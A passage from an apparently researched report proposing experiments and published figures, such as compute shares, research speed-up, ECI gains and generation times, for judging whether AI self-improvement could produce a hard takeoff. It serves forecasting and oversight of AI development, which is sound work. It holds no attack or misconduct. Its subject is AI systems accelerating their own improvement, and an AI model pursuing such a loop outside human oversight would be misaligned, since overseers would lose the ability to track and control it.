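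The teams compared would have to differ greatly in labour. In the CES formula, with equal weights on labour and compute, doubling the labour makes progress 1.41 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 1.38 times as fast if ρ is −0.4. No realistic experiment could distinguish those results. With 100 times the labour, the figures are 10 and 3.9, which would be easy to tell apart.

A laboratory can give a team 100 times as many AI agents, which it can't do with people. Cunningham and colleagues suggest AI labour only as a cheaper substitute for human labour in the experiment, but it would also be closer to the situation the claim describes. The result would apply only to the agents tested, however, and better ones might make more use of the same chips. The cheapest option they suggest is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. This would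 be easy, but managers would have to guess, and even accurate answers about a doubling would be of little use in predicting the effect of a 100-fold increase.

Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomised trial of how much extra AI capability raises productivity, which could measure the missing factor in the three-factor test. A laboratory could give some teams its newest model and others an older one. The effect of a one-point ECI gap would probably be too small to detect, but over five points the threshold of 15 percent per point compounds to slightly more than a doubling of research effort. The trial would need to measure improvements in the algorithms rather than the amount of code written.

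Laboratories could also repeat Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of older and newer algorithms at several scales, using last year's methods and this year's. If nearly all the compute savings came at the largest scale, the past rate of progress would be a poor guide to how fast AI could improve its own algorithms with a fixed supply of chips. Only a few companies could afford the largest runs, but they already do runs of that size.

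### Figures laboratories could publish

Experiments like these would take months, but some useful figures require little more than good records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures. Several deal with human oversight of AI, and the ones below are most relevant to the loop.

| Measure | What a change could mean | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
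| How research compute is divided between uses | A growing share for running AI suggests more automation | The AI may be doing low-value work |
| Compute as a share of all research spending | A rise suggests that AI is replacing staff | The laboratory may simply have bought more chips |
| Number of researchers | A fall suggests that AI has taken over their work | The company may be short of money |
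| How researchers spend their time | Shows which tasks still need people | Staff may dislike tracking software |
| Results of people, AI, and people with AI on the same tasks | AI is close to replacing researchers when adding a person no longer helps | The test tasks may be tidier than real research |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | A faster fall means faster algorithmic progress | AI may not be the cause |

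Chan, Padarath and colleagues write that companies could report researcher numbers and the two compute measures fairly easily, and that outside groups could estimate some of these from public sources. For commercially sensitive figures, they suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and possibly publish only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a single laboratory pulling far ahead.

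No measure on the list is enough by itself, but several changing together would be much more convincing. If a laboratory spent a growing share of its budget on running AI, its researchers spent less time on experiments, and its algorithms improved faster than its spending grew, it would be hard to explain all three changes unless AI was improving its own algorithms. If the first two happened but algorithms improved no faster, AI would be replacing research labour without speeding up research.

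Ord would add generation times to the list and suggests that governments could require laboratories to report them, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. This would be one of the more useful requirements for judging whether a takeoff could be hard, since long generation times can slow even a strong self-improvement loop.

### What a limited period of data can show

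Ord also warns that no finite amount of data can prove or rule out an intelligence explosion, in the sense of capability reaching infinity by a finite date. The outcome depends on the whole future path of the loop, and fast growth later can make up for slow growth now. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, this would count in many economic models as the start of an explosion. But if the monthly rate simply kept rising by ten percentage points each month, capability would never reach infinity by any finite date.

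A hard takeoff requires only a large, finite rise, so it is easier to test for, but a small error near the threshold can still change the answer. The loop fades if the product is 0.9 and accelerates if it is 1.1, and the uplift figure alone could be wrong by a factor of two. One reading slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence. Readings that rise over several generations of models, while the generations get shorter, would be much stronger evidence.

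In the table below, a dagger (†) marks a threshold suggested here, with no published standard behind it.

| Measurement | Latest reading | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort gained per ECI point | About 9%, probably an overestimate | Above 15%, if r is 1 (Cunningham and colleagues) | Still below 9%† when AI does most research tasks |
| Returns to research, r | About 1, measured while compute was growing | Above 1 on a fixed stock of chips | Below 1 on a fixed stock of chips |
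| Yearly rise in the best ECI score | 14 points since September 2024 | At least 28 points† for a year, without faster growth in spending | Still about 14 points† when AI leads most research |
| Speed-up of a laboratory's research caused by AI | About 1.7 at Anthropic, with a range of 1.2 to 2.4 | Above 2 and rising with each new model† | Still below 2† when AI does most research tasks |
| Share of research spending used to run AI researchers | Not published | Above half†, with research speeding up | Above half†, with no speed-up |
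| Gain from 100 times the AI labour on the same chips | Not tested | Tenfold or more† | Less than fourfold† |
| Compute saved by new algorithms at different scales | Larger savings at larger scales, in data to 2023 | Similar savings at every scale | Savings only in the largest runs |
| Generation time for pretraining | Three months or more | One month or less† | Still three months or more† when AI does most research tasks |
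| Who does the research during a hard takeoff | No hard takeoff so far | Mostly AI | Mostly people |
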